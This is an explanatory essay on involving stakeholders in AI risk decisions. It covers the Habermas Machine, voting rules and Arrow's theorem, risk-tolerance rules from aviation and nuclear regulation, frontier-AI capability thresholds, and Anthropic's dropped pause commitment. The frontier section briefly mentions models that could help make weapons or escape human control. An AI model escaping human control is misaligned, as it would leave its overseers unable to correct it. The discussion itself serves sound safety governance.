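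People's general values are a poor guide to their answers about specific cases, because people can agree on a word while picturing different situations, and because agreeing doesn't require them to give anything up. Almost every filer would tell the invented office that privacy matters. Yet the filer who objected to the office's model reading her bank statements was willing to share her yearly total, and one of the foster carers wanted the office to check her records. Neither answer follows from a high score for privacy. Asking about cases has a limit too, since OpenAI's participants could react only to the requests its researchers had selected. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still listed collective alignment among the feedback methods the company was investing in, but it did not say that the public would get a share in the decisions.

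### The Habermas Machine

Neither company's participants discussed anything with one another. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested whether AI could make discussion practical for large numbers of people. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under fair conditions will reach agreement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) tried the system on 5,734 people in the UK.

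In a typical round, five people privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted many group statements, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings to run a simulated election and showed the group the top drafts. The participants ranked those drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system then produced revised statements, which the participants ranked again. A round took about 15 minutes.

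In 75 groups, a sixth person also wrote a statement for the group and earned a bonus if it beat the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside readers found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but detected no difference in how fairly the two summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced facilitator.

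Participants agreed more after the exercise. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, and this gap grew by about eight percentage points. It did not change in groups where people only read and rated one another's opinions. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the procedure mattered more than the use of a machine.

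The statements reflected minority opinions as well as those of the majority. Where a group disagreed, the minority made up 29% of it on average, and the first statements gave the minority's opinions a weight of 29%. That weight rose to 36% after the criticisms, but opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Over three one-hour sessions, opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. The members heard no expert evidence, and the system cannot check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief may agree on it.

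Critics doubt that agreement on a text is the right goal. An article in Communications of the ACM points out that the study did not measure whether participants came to understand or respect their opponents, so the machine may only have found wording that both sides could accept. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas never meant deliberation to aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues answer that a good group statement can record a disagreement, and people may endorse it because they consider the process fair. For risk management, the record of disagreement is probably the most useful part. If the invented office received only a statement that everyone could accept, it might never learn why foster carers objected to the model.

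Since 2024, attention has moved from the AI mediator to the participants. The Habermas Machine used Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, and current models can handle far more text. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that people's time is now the constraint, because they still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. It therefore proposes AI representatives that deliberate on their behalf. Trust may be another obstacle. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, an AI-run deliberation about an AI system will miss the people most likely to object to that system.

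### Checking the answers

The answers from all of these exercises depend partly on how the organisers ask, and wording is the best-known problem. The invented office could describe the same plan by asking "Should we use a model to catch more tax cheats?" or "Should a computer help decide whom we investigate?" If it gave each version to a random half of its sample and found 70% support on one and 45% on the other, it should report both figures and conclude that many filers have no settled view, which an average of 57.5% would hide.

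Asking the same people a question twice can also show how many changed their minds, which overall percentages can hide. If 60% of a panel support the model in March and 60% support it in May, a fifth of the panel may have switched to support while another fifth switched away. The office can see this only by comparing each person's answers. If it gives the panel new information between the two surveys, such as the 11% chance of a needless audit for lower-income filers, it can also estimate how much that fact matters to them. A separate group that doesn't receive the information should also answer twice, because some people would have changed their minds anyway.

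Asking filers for their reasons helps the office interpret a survey result, because people can oppose the same feature for reasons that need different remedies. Open answers take longer to analyse, but the office could code a random sample of a few hundred by hand, using the coding manual from its interviews.

Finally, organisers should return their summary to participants and ask what it gets wrong. Tests of the Habermas Machine provide unusually good evidence that this helps. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To check that participants were not just rewarding their own effort, Tessler and colleagues had another set of people write criticisms and then compare revisions that used them with revisions that ignored them. People preferred the revisions that used their criticisms.

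In the invented office, staff might send the panel a summary with the line "filers accept the use of income data". The filer who agreed to share her yearly total could then point out that she had not agreed to share a list of payments. The office should show the summary to the panel as a whole and to the people who disagreed with the majority, who are the most likely to notice that something is missing.

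### Language models in place of stakeholders

Surveys and deliberation take weeks, but a language model can play the part of a stakeholder, such as a worried taxpayer, in seconds. *Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for risk assessment. The input is a one-line description of an AI system, such as one that decides whether to block a bank customer's transactions as possible fraud. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, lists the people who would use the system and those it would affect directly or indirectly. The tool then describes the use from each stakeholder's position and asks a language model which risks in a standard IBM catalogue apply.

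Because small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, Yadav and colleagues rephrased each description in six ways. They discarded rephrasings that produced no risks, and recorded a risk for a stakeholder only if it appeared in every remaining version. They then generated rules to explain each judgement. Each rule has an "if" part, with the considerations that support the judgement, and a "despite" part, with those that count against it. When one stakeholder's "if" resembles another's "despite", the same consideration supports one judgement and counts against the other. For instance, one stakeholder might see no risk because a human reviews every decision, while another sees a risk despite the review.

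In the fraud case, the eight simulated stakeholders disagreed on 20 of the 30 risks. Stakeholders disagreed on 10 of 47 risks for a medical diagnosis system and 14 of 25 for a self-driving vehicle. These figures probably exaggerate the conflict. A single dissenter among eight or nine stakeholders counts as a disagreement, and a risk that appeared in all but one of the rephrasings counts as no risk. Some apparent conflicts may therefore come from unstable output rather than different interests.

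This kind of simulation is very useful as preparation. It costs almost nothing, takes none of the foster carers' time and can run before an organisation has found anyone to interview. The invented office could use it to look for groups missing from its list of stakeholders or to draft interview questions. A team of salaried officials might well learn something from a simulated street trader, at least that they need to interview real street traders.

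Simulating stakeholders is a poor replacement for asking them. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that invented stakeholders may not capture the complexity and unpredictability of real situations, and leave feedback from real ones to future work. A model can repeat what people like foster carers have written, but it has no record of what happened when this office audited this carer, and the groups that an organisation most easily overlooks may also have written the least. The office could also rerun the simulation until it got answers it liked. A simulated filer cannot refuse consent, lodge an appeal or complain that the office ignored her. The Habermas Machine also predicts people's preferences, but it uses the predictions to choose drafts, which the people themselves then rank and criticise.

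Yadav and colleagues did not compare their simulated stakeholders with real ones, so their study cannot show how often the simulated judgements were right. The invented office could make its own small comparison. It could list every concern the simulated carers raised, then interview ten foster carers and count how many of their concerns were missing from the list and how many listed concerns none of them recognised. Until then, it should label anything in its risk records that came from a simulated stakeholder as a guess.

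## Weighing values that conflict

An organisation may learn from interviews, surveys and deliberation that people want incompatible things, but somebody still has to choose between them. Suppose the invented tax office could audit 1,000 returns at random, use its model without restriction, or use the model with an equal-treatment limit, so that no income group's rate of needless audits exceeds another's by more than half. Staff score each option from 0 to 100 on revenue, equal treatment and privacy, where higher is better. Both versions of the model read records other than the return, so both score 40 on privacy.

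| Option | Revenue | Equal treatment | Privacy | Officials' total | Filers' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | 10 | 100 | 100 | 46 | 82 |
| Unrestricted model | 90 | 20 | 40 | 66 | 40 |
| Limited model | 60 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 64 |

The totals come from weighted scoring. Each group divides a weight of 1 among the three values, multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results. Officials give revenue a weight of 0.6 and the other two values 0.2 each. Filers give revenue 0.2, equal treatment 0.5 and privacy 0.3. The officials' total for the unrestricted model is 0.6 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 66.

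### How the rule decides the result

Officials prefer the unrestricted model and filers prefer random audits, so the office needs a rule for combining their views.

| Rule | Random audits | Unrestricted model | Limited model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the two totals | 64 | 53 | 62 | Random audits |
| Maximise the lower total | 46 | 40 | 60 | Limited model |
| Ranking vote | 2 | 2 | 2 | Tie |

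In the ranking vote, each group gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third. If officials had slightly more voting power, the unrestricted model would win, and if filers had slightly more, random audits would win. The limited model could not win outright, although neither group ranks it last.

The scores and weights are the same in every row, so the result depends on the choice of rule, which is a value judgement. Averaging lets a large gain for one group make up for another group's loss, which is easier to defend if gains and losses even out over many decisions. Maximising the lower total gives priority to the worst-off group, which makes more sense if the same people would otherwise keep losing. But its result depends on how the office divides people into groups. If foster carers were counted separately, theirs might be the lowest total.

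Both rules also reward exaggeration. If officials claimed to care only about revenue, the unrestricted model would have the highest average, at 65. If filers claimed to care only about privacy, their total for the limited model would drop to 40, and the rule that maximises the lower total would select random audits.

An office should agree on a rule before it sees what each rule would decide. Otherwise, it could pick whichever gave the answer it wanted. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a way of dividing a community's budget in which participants help set the rule's parameters before it runs. Afterwards, each participant gets a "voting receipt" that shows how their share of the budget was spent.

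### Arrow's theorem

Suppose a panel of three people votes on the invented office's options two at a time. Their rankings are:

| Panel member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Unrestricted model | Limited model | Random audits |
| Lower-income filer | Limited model | Random audits | Unrestricted model |
| Privacy campaigner | Random audits | Unrestricted model | Limited model |

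The campaigner ranks the limited model last because she expects the office to collect more data to enforce the limit. Two of the three prefer the unrestricted model to the limited one, two prefer the limited model to random audits, and two prefer random audits to the unrestricted model. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whoever sets the order of voting can pick the winner. If the panel first votes between the two models and then between the winner and random audits, random audits win. If it starts with random audits against the limited model, the unrestricted model wins.

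The Marquis de Condorcet described such circles in 1785. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out his result. When there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, no rule that uses only those rankings can always:

- produce a consistent overall ranking, with no circles;
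- put one option above another whenever everyone does;
- avoid making one person's preferences decisive whatever the others want; and
- compare any two options using only people's rankings of those two.

The ranking vote, known as the Borda rule, breaks the last condition. Suppose three members of a five-person panel rank the unrestricted model first, the limited model second and random audits third. The other two rank the limited model first, random audits second and the unrestricted model third. The limited model wins with 7 points, against 6 for the unrestricted model and 2 for random audits. But if the office takes random audits, which nobody ranked first, off the ballot, the unrestricted model wins by three votes to two.

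Some political theorists conclude that government by the will of the people is an illusion. Others reply that a good rule need not meet all of Arrow's conditions, which seems more useful for risk management. An organisation can give up the condition that matters least to it. It may also find that people's actual preferences do not produce a circle. In the panel of three, for example, the circle could not arise if nobody ranked the limited model last.

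Another way to avoid the problem is to use scores, which show how strongly people prefer one option to another. Arrow rejected this because he saw no meaningful way to add one person's satisfaction to another's. When the office averages the officials' 46 and the filers' 82, it assumes that a point means the same to both groups. That may be a reasonable convention for sharing influence, but the office can't check whether it is true.

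### What a weight means

Even one group's weights are meaningless until the office states what the points on each scale stand for. Suppose 100 points for revenue stand for $10 million in recovered tax, and an analyst then redefines them as $20 million because filers owe that much in total. The revenue scores halve to 5, 45 and 30. With the same weights, the officials' totals become 43 for random audits, 39 for the unrestricted model and 42 for the limited model. Officials now seem to favour random audits, although neither the facts nor their opinions have changed.

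A weight therefore expresses how much a move along one scale is worth compared with a move along another, not how important a value is in general. To set a weight, it is better to ask officials whether they would give up $3 million in revenue to reduce lower-income filers' chance of a needless audit from three times that of higher-income filers to one and a half times. Asking them "How important is revenue?" won't produce a usable weight.

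The office can also check how precise the weights need to be. If it splits the weight not given to revenue equally between the other two values, random audits score highest when revenue's weight is below about 0.44, the limited model scores highest between about 0.44 and 0.5, and the unrestricted model scores highest above 0.5. Two officials who disagree about whether revenue's weight should be 0.6 or 0.8 would both choose the unrestricted model, so they don't need to agree on the weight.

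A deeper objection is that some values can't be compared. Imagine an official who can't decide whether $3 million is worth more or less than keeping filers' bank records private. If she valued the two equally, an extra $100 would settle the matter. If it doesn't, perhaps neither is better and they aren't equal either. A sceptic could answer that she is merely unsure which is worth more. Either way, the office has to choose. Its choice will imply a rate of exchange between money and privacy, but it won't show that the rate was justified.

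When a comparison is this doubtful, the office should give reasons for its choice as well as a total. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition* (2026) warns that numerical evaluations can sidestep the ambiguity in a conflict between values. *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (2024), a workbook, has project teams discuss pairs of conflicting values, looking first at consequences and then at principles, and write a plan for balancing them. The discussion has to start early because, as *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out, the way developers build a model limits which priorities it can reflect. If the invented office never recorded filers' income groups, for example, it could not offer anyone the limited model.

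### Limits that no gain can buy off

In a weighted sum, a high score on one value can make up for a zero on another. With the officials' weights, an option that scored 100 on revenue and 0 on both equal treatment and privacy would total 60, the same as the limited model. A minimum threshold prevents this. If the office rejects any option that scores below 50 on equal treatment, it rules out the unrestricted model no matter how much tax that model recovers.

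Where to set a threshold depends on how much risk is acceptable, and the choice can decide the outcome. If the office also required a score of at least 30 on revenue, only the limited model would remain, while requiring at least 50 on privacy instead would leave only random audits.

Rights usually work as limits, and much of their purpose is to protect a few people from a plan that suits everyone else. Suppose that singling out the 60 foster carers would reduce each carer's welfare by 100 points and raise that of each of the other 9,940 filers by one point. The plan would gain 9,940 points and lose 6,000, so it would be approved if the decision depended only on total welfare. Giving the carers' right more weight would only increase the gain the majority needed to override it.

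Rules based purely on preferences have a similar weakness, because a right counts only if enough people want to respect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related proof by the economist Amartya Sen that a rule which accepts any set of preferences and follows unanimous ones can't also guarantee each person the final say over some private matters.

Limits have their own difficulties. Rights can conflict with one another, and courts often allow governments to restrict them for a good enough reason. Measures of equal treatment can conflict too, so a limit has to specify which one it uses. An office that treated every interest as a right might have no options left. It seems best to keep a few limits for serious wrongs to individuals and weigh the rest. The invented office could rule out auditing people because of where they were born, however much revenue that would raise,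 but weigh costs and benefits when deciding how many audits to do.

### Value dams and flows

In value dams and flows, a method from value sensitive design, a team first drops any feature that even a small share of stakeholders strongly opposes (a dam). From the rest, it favours features that many people like (flows). Friedman and colleagues report that projects have set the threshold for a dam at roughly 7–10% of stakeholders, but consider the right figure an open research question. One team used the method to decide when a phone safety app should not collect data about teenagers and pass it to their parents.

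*Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (2010), the heart implant study by Denning, Borning and colleagues, shows how strict a dam can be. Eleven patients gave usable ratings of eight security designs, five of which are in the table.

| Design | Liked | Disliked |
|---|---|---|
| Device that medical staff hold against the patient | 27% | 0% |
| Wristband that warns of magnets and calls for help | 45% | 27% |
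| Implant that opens access when it detects an emergency | 27% | 18% |
| Tattooed password visible only under ultraviolet light | 18% | 27% |
| Visible tattooed password | 9% | 55% |

If any dislike counts as strong opposition, a 10% dam removes every design except the hand-held device, which only three patients liked. Denning and colleagues therefore looked for a set of designs that patients could choose from. The hand-held device and the wristband together gave seven of the 11 patients something they liked. Adding the ultraviolet tattoo raised this to nine, because the two people who liked it liked neither of the others. Every patient also had at least one option that they didn't dislike. But staff might take longer to deal with several systems in an emergency.

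Offering a choice doesn't work for every decision. The hypothetical tax office could not let filers choose how it selects audits, because tax evaders would pick whichever method was least likely to catch them. The dam would also depend on whom the office counted. Foster carers make up 0.6% of filers, so even if all of them objected, they would fall far short of the 7% threshold. Applying the threshold within each group would protect them but also let a handful of people block almost anything. The office would have to examine the reasons for an objection before treating it as a dam, since people who hide income would strongly oppose any effective audit.

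### Designing the conflict away

Sometimes a new design makes the choice much easier. Suppose the invented office asks why its model needs bank records and finds that a few extra lines on the tax form would do nearly as well. A limited model that read only the new form might score 55 on revenue, 80 on equal treatment and 90 on privacy. Its total would be 67 for officials, one point more than the unrestricted model, and 78 for filers. It would rank first whether the office compared the average of the two totals, the lower of the two totals or the points in a ranking vote, so the office would no longer need to agree on which rule to use.

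Such a design won't always exist, and engineers who want to avoid an argument may score a design too generously. Teams may also miss the conflict they need to resolve. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI* (2026), designers each developed an idea around a single value. This seemed to help them focus, but it hid conflicts with other values. The office might do better to ask its designers to both protect privacy and recover at least $5 million than to give them either goal alone.

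### WeBuildAI

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to carry out the whole process with a working charity, from learning individuals' preferences to recommending decisions. The charity, 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh, matches surplus food from shops and other donors with organisations such as food pantries, and volunteers deliver it. Staff often chose recipients for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending more food to poorer areas could mean longer drives, so the charity had to balance equity against efficiency.

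The project built on *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which had modelled people's answers to moral dilemmas. Over a year, donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff helped build models of their preferences. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation. The organisations differed in factors such as travel time, local poverty and how recently they had received food. Software used the answers to estimate how much weight the person gave each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Of the 15 people who completed every stage, ten chose the model learned from their answers to represent them and five chose their own rules.

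The two methods could produce different priorities for the same person. One employee's written rule favoured poverty and income, but her answers about particular cases favoured travel time. She chose the model learned from her answers because she thought it fitted the charity's daily work. Lee and colleagues tested the learned models on 50 new questions, and the models predicted between 56% and 94% of a participant's answers. The models' errors are a good reason to let people inspect, and if necessary reject, a model that will vote on their behalf.

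For each donation, every participant's model ranked the eligible organisations, and the Borda rule combined the rankings. All but one participant thought voting power should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave 46% of it to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Only three staff members took part, so each had about 15 of every 100 votes. A human dispatcher would see the top 12 organisations and make the final choice.

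Lee and colleagues then ran the combined system, which included 23 people's models, on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one organisation receives them all.

| Measure | Staff's past choices | Combined models |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
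| Median delivery distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The system did better on both equity and distance, so the conflict between them was milder than it had seemed. But the comparison shows little about the value of voting. Staff tended to pick organisations they remembered, and a program that considered all of them might have spread the food more evenly no matter who designed it. Choosing at random brought the index down to 32. A fairer test would have included a formula written by staff alone. The results also come from a simulation rather than live deliveries.

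Taking part changed what people knew and thought. One employee realised that volunteers cared less about travel time than she had assumed. Participants said their involvement made the system fairer, although one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

The people who ate the food had no vote, and staff at the recipient organisations represented them instead. Lee and colleagues explained that these people generally didn't know how the donations reached them, and that the charity had no contact details for them. The participants had volunteered in response to an email from the charity, and nearly all of them were white.

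Other researchers have taken up the idea. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) lists kidney donation and content recommendation among the later applications. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that a similar vote could govern AI systems assembled from many contributors' models, but does not implement one.

### Calculating how far to reduce each risk

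*Optimizing Ethical Risk Reduction for Medical Intelligent Systems with Constraint Programming* (Brayé, Bricout et al., 2025) presents a method that uses ethical requirements instead of votes to calculate target scores for a medical AI system's risks. A group of experts, who are supposed to represent all users and stakeholders, first sets a threshold between 0 and 1 for each requirement, where lower is stricter. For a tool that diagnoses skin cancer, they might set a strict threshold for explainability and a looser one for environmental impact. The method also uses a matrix that rates, from 0 to 1, how closely each risk relates to each requirement.

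Each risk's score depends on its likelihood and severity, which the software measures on six-point scales. The experts can average the two, multiply them, or multiply likelihood by the square of severity. The choice affects which risks come first. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, the first two formulas give the same score to a mild risk with likelihood 0.8 and severity 0.2 as to a grave risk with likelihood 0.2 and severity 0.8. The third makes the grave risk's score four times as high as the mild risk's.

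The method then solves this problem:

Maximise min(Q₁, …, Qₙ)

subject to Σⱼ mᵢⱼQⱼ / Σⱼ mᵢⱼ ≤ cᵢ for every requirement i

Here Qⱼ is the score of risk j, mᵢⱼ is its link to requirement i, and cᵢ is that requirement's threshold. For each requirement, the method averages the risk scores, weighted by how closely each risk is related to the requirement, and keeps the result below the threshold. Reducing risks costs money, so the method maximises the lowest risk score to find the loosest targets that the thresholds allow. The experts then choose measures to meet these targets, such as alerts or anonymised data.

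Brayé and colleagues tested three kinds of solver on 810 randomly generated problems, with up to 500 risks and 400 requirements. Constraint programming, which eliminates combinations that break the rules, was the fastest. It took less than a second per problem when the risk score was an average or a simple product. When the score used severity squared, it found the best answer and proved it was the best within five minutes for 77 of the 81 combinations of problem size. The tests measured only the solvers' speed, since they involved no real device, experts or patients.

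The problem is also much simpler than the software makes it look. If every risk scored above the strictest threshold, the average for that requirement would too. Setting every risk at that threshold satisfies all the requirements. The highest possible minimum is therefore the strictest threshold, or the nearest available score below it, regardless of the values in the matrix.

If the invented tax office set thresholds of 0.2 for equal treatment and 0.4 for privacy, the formula would give every risk a target of 0.2, including one that affected only privacy. The office might then pay for twice as much privacy protection as it had asked for. A more useful formula would include the cost of each measure and identify the cheapest combination that met all the thresholds.

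## Setting how much risk is acceptable

Someone has to choose thresholds such as 0.2 for equal treatment. The software for medical risks used thresholds set by a panel of experts, but gave the experts no help in choosing them. Regulators of aircraft, ships and nuclear plants have dealt with this problem for decades, and an organisation that uses AI can borrow their rules.

### Rules for fixing a tolerance

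The simplest rule is a numerical limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from several industries. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1 million.

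Limits on the yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. They also depend on how regulators group the risks. American rocket launches once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same total. If a company could keep dividing its risks into smaller categories, each with the same limit, it could meet every limit while its total risk grew.

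Regulators can also compare a new risk with risks that people already accept. Some have used everyday activities such as driving for comparison, and American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal. In the invented tax office, random selection gives every filer a 10% chance of an audit. The model lowers that chance to 7.3% on average for accurate filers, which seems acceptable by comparison, but raises it to 10.9% for accurate filers with lower incomes. The comparison also assumes that people accepted the old risk, when they may have had no way to refuse it.

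A third rule, common in Britain, requires an organisation to keep reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Regulators usually combine it with two numerical limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce, and a risk below the lower limit needs no further reduction. A risk between the limits must be "as low as reasonably practicable".

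Cost-benefit analysis is less demanding, since it requires a safety measure only if the benefit exceeds the cost. Few regulators seem to have used it systematically to set limits. Shipping regulators did, by calculating aviation's benefit per death and applying the same ratio to ships. They measured benefit by company revenue, which Koessler and colleagues consider a poor guide for AI because a scientific advance may be worth far more to society than to the company that made it.

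Finally, an organisation can ban an activity however unlikely the harm, as the invented office might ban audits based on place of birth. A ban gives up all the activity's benefits, which is a lot to lose when a cheap control could fix the risk.

These rules can lead to different decisions about the same risk. Suppose the invented office's model stores bank records, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that all 10,000 filers' records leak. A more secure server would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000 and cost $20,000 a year. On average, it would prevent 10,000 × (0.001 − 0.0001) = 9 leaked records a year. If the office values preventing each one at $1,000, the benefit is $9,000 a year.

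| Rule | The office's test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical limit | Each filer's risk must be below 1 in 500 a year | No server needed |
| Cost-benefit | The benefit must exceed the cost | Don't buy the server |
| Gross disproportion | The office may refuse only if the cost is over three times the benefit | Buy the server |
| Ban | The model may not store bank records | Delete the records |

The office chose "three times" itself. If it had chosen "twice", it could have refused to buy the server, which illustrates why critics call the British rule vague. The average of nine records also doesn't show that all the harm would come in a rare bad year, when every record would leak. Many regulators therefore set separate limits on the risk to one individual and the risk of a single event that harms many people.

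### Who decides

In version 1.0 of its framework, NIST expects organisations to define a "reasonable" risk tolerance where no law or professional guideline sets one. It advises them to stop developing and using a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks sufficiently. But each organisation decides what counts as sufficient, although NIST acknowledges that the residual risk falls directly on users and affected communities.

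Article 9 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a numerical limit either, so a regulator who thinks a provider has accepted too much risk has no figure to cite. Providers must reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must then be "judged to be acceptable". Judging the total as well as each part makes it harder to hide a large risk by dividing it into smaller ones. The Act doesn't specify who judges, but in practice the provider does, and it also profits from the sale.

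People who bear a risk without sharing its benefit have a strong claim to a say in how much of it is acceptable. Someone who gains from an activity and bears none of its danger has a reason to set the limit too high, even if they are honest. Those at risk could be given a public consultation rather than a veto, as American nuclear regulators did when they set their safety goals in 1983. Limits could also be stricter for people who are especially exposed, as they are for risks from American oil and gas facilities to people in schools, hospitals and prisons. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are the most legitimate people to set limits for advanced AI, because companies otherwise make the choice for everyone whenever they release a model.

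The opposing argument is that the public judges rare, severe risks badly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of AI causing a major harmful event by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predictions) put it at 70%, while the public put it at 35%. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) says people may struggle with the idea of extinction because they avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and have nothing in their own lives to compare it with. In its test of messages on 1,063 people, the extinction theme mobilised people least, and jobs and children mobilised them most.

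This is a good reason not to ask the public how likely a catastrophe is, but a much weaker reason not to ask how much risk they would accept, since someone can be wrong about the odds and still be entitled to refuse the risk. Experts disagree about the odds too. But people asked to set a limit would need help with the numbers, because few have a feel for the difference between one in 10,000 and one in a million.

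### Risk and capability thresholds for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, worry that their models could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, or could escape human control. There are few past incidents to estimate these risks from, and the people who might be harmed live all over the world.

Koessler and colleagues distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold is a limit on how much risk is acceptable, such as the most a model may raise the chance of a successful biological attack. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model's developer needs stronger safeguards, such as being able to guide a novice through making a weapon. Risk thresholds are better founded because they concern the harm itself, but capability thresholds are easier to apply because a developer can test what a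 model can do. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding whether to proceed.

An invented example shows how a limit on risk can lead to a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack. Ten groups a year attempt an attack, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. A model that can coach novices would raise each group's chance to 1 in 10,000. The added risk is about 10 × (0.0001 − 0.00001) = 0.0009, nine times the limit, so the ability to coach novices becomes a capability threshold. Safeguards that stopped 90% of this added risk would cut it to 0.00009, just within the limit. But if 20 groups were trying instead of ten, the added risk with the same safeguards would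 be nearly twice the limit.

The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody knows such inputs precisely. Companies can also use the uncertainty to produce a conveniently low estimate. One remedy is to have separate assessors estimate the risk at each stage of an attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon, so that none of them controls the final figure. Koessler and colleagues conclude that, until estimates improve, risk thresholds should inform decisions about frontier AI but not determine them.

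If a company uses competitors' models as the baseline and counts only the risk its own model adds, a dangerous model may look harmless. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

### How companies set their own limits

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that could cause harm on a large scale. For each such risk, a developer defines measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin for mistakes in its tests and safeguards. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, individually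 and together. This is more demanding than Article 9 because the developer has to define the tiers in advance and publish at least a summary of its reasoning, though it still decides how much risk is acceptable.

Company frameworks follow a similar pattern. Anthropic published the first in 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets capability levels that call for safeguards, but does not set a maximum acceptable probability of severe harm.

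Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is similar. Its thresholds include a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage, and a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. For the weapons threshold, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that users will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. How much added risk is acceptable depends on the meaning of "significantly", and two honest engineers could disagree about that by a factor of a hundred.

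### Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment

Anthropic earlier described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". This implied it would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned several stronger ones into recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

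Anthropic reasoned that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. A footnote in the old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They argue that leaving in place a promise the company was unlikely to honour would have been worse than admitting the problem, and would have tempted the company to understate the risk its models added. The new policy also requires regular risk reports on public models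 and some internal ones.

They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model whose risk is unacceptable. A pause would have been a believable warning because it is costly, whereas a report in which Anthropic finds the risk too high but justifies release anyway would attract much less attention. Other companies may also weaken their own promises without adding any transparency. In October, a critic's list of complaints about Anthropic still included the abandoned commitments. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

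Anthropic's argument is plausible as a claim about strategy, because one company's pause might not make the world safer. But it doesn't show that the remaining risk is acceptable to the people who bear it. If every company reasoned this way, competition, rather than anyone's deliberate choice, would determine how much risk is tolerated. Anthropic itself concludes that the best solution is probably for outside bodies to govern all the leading developers.

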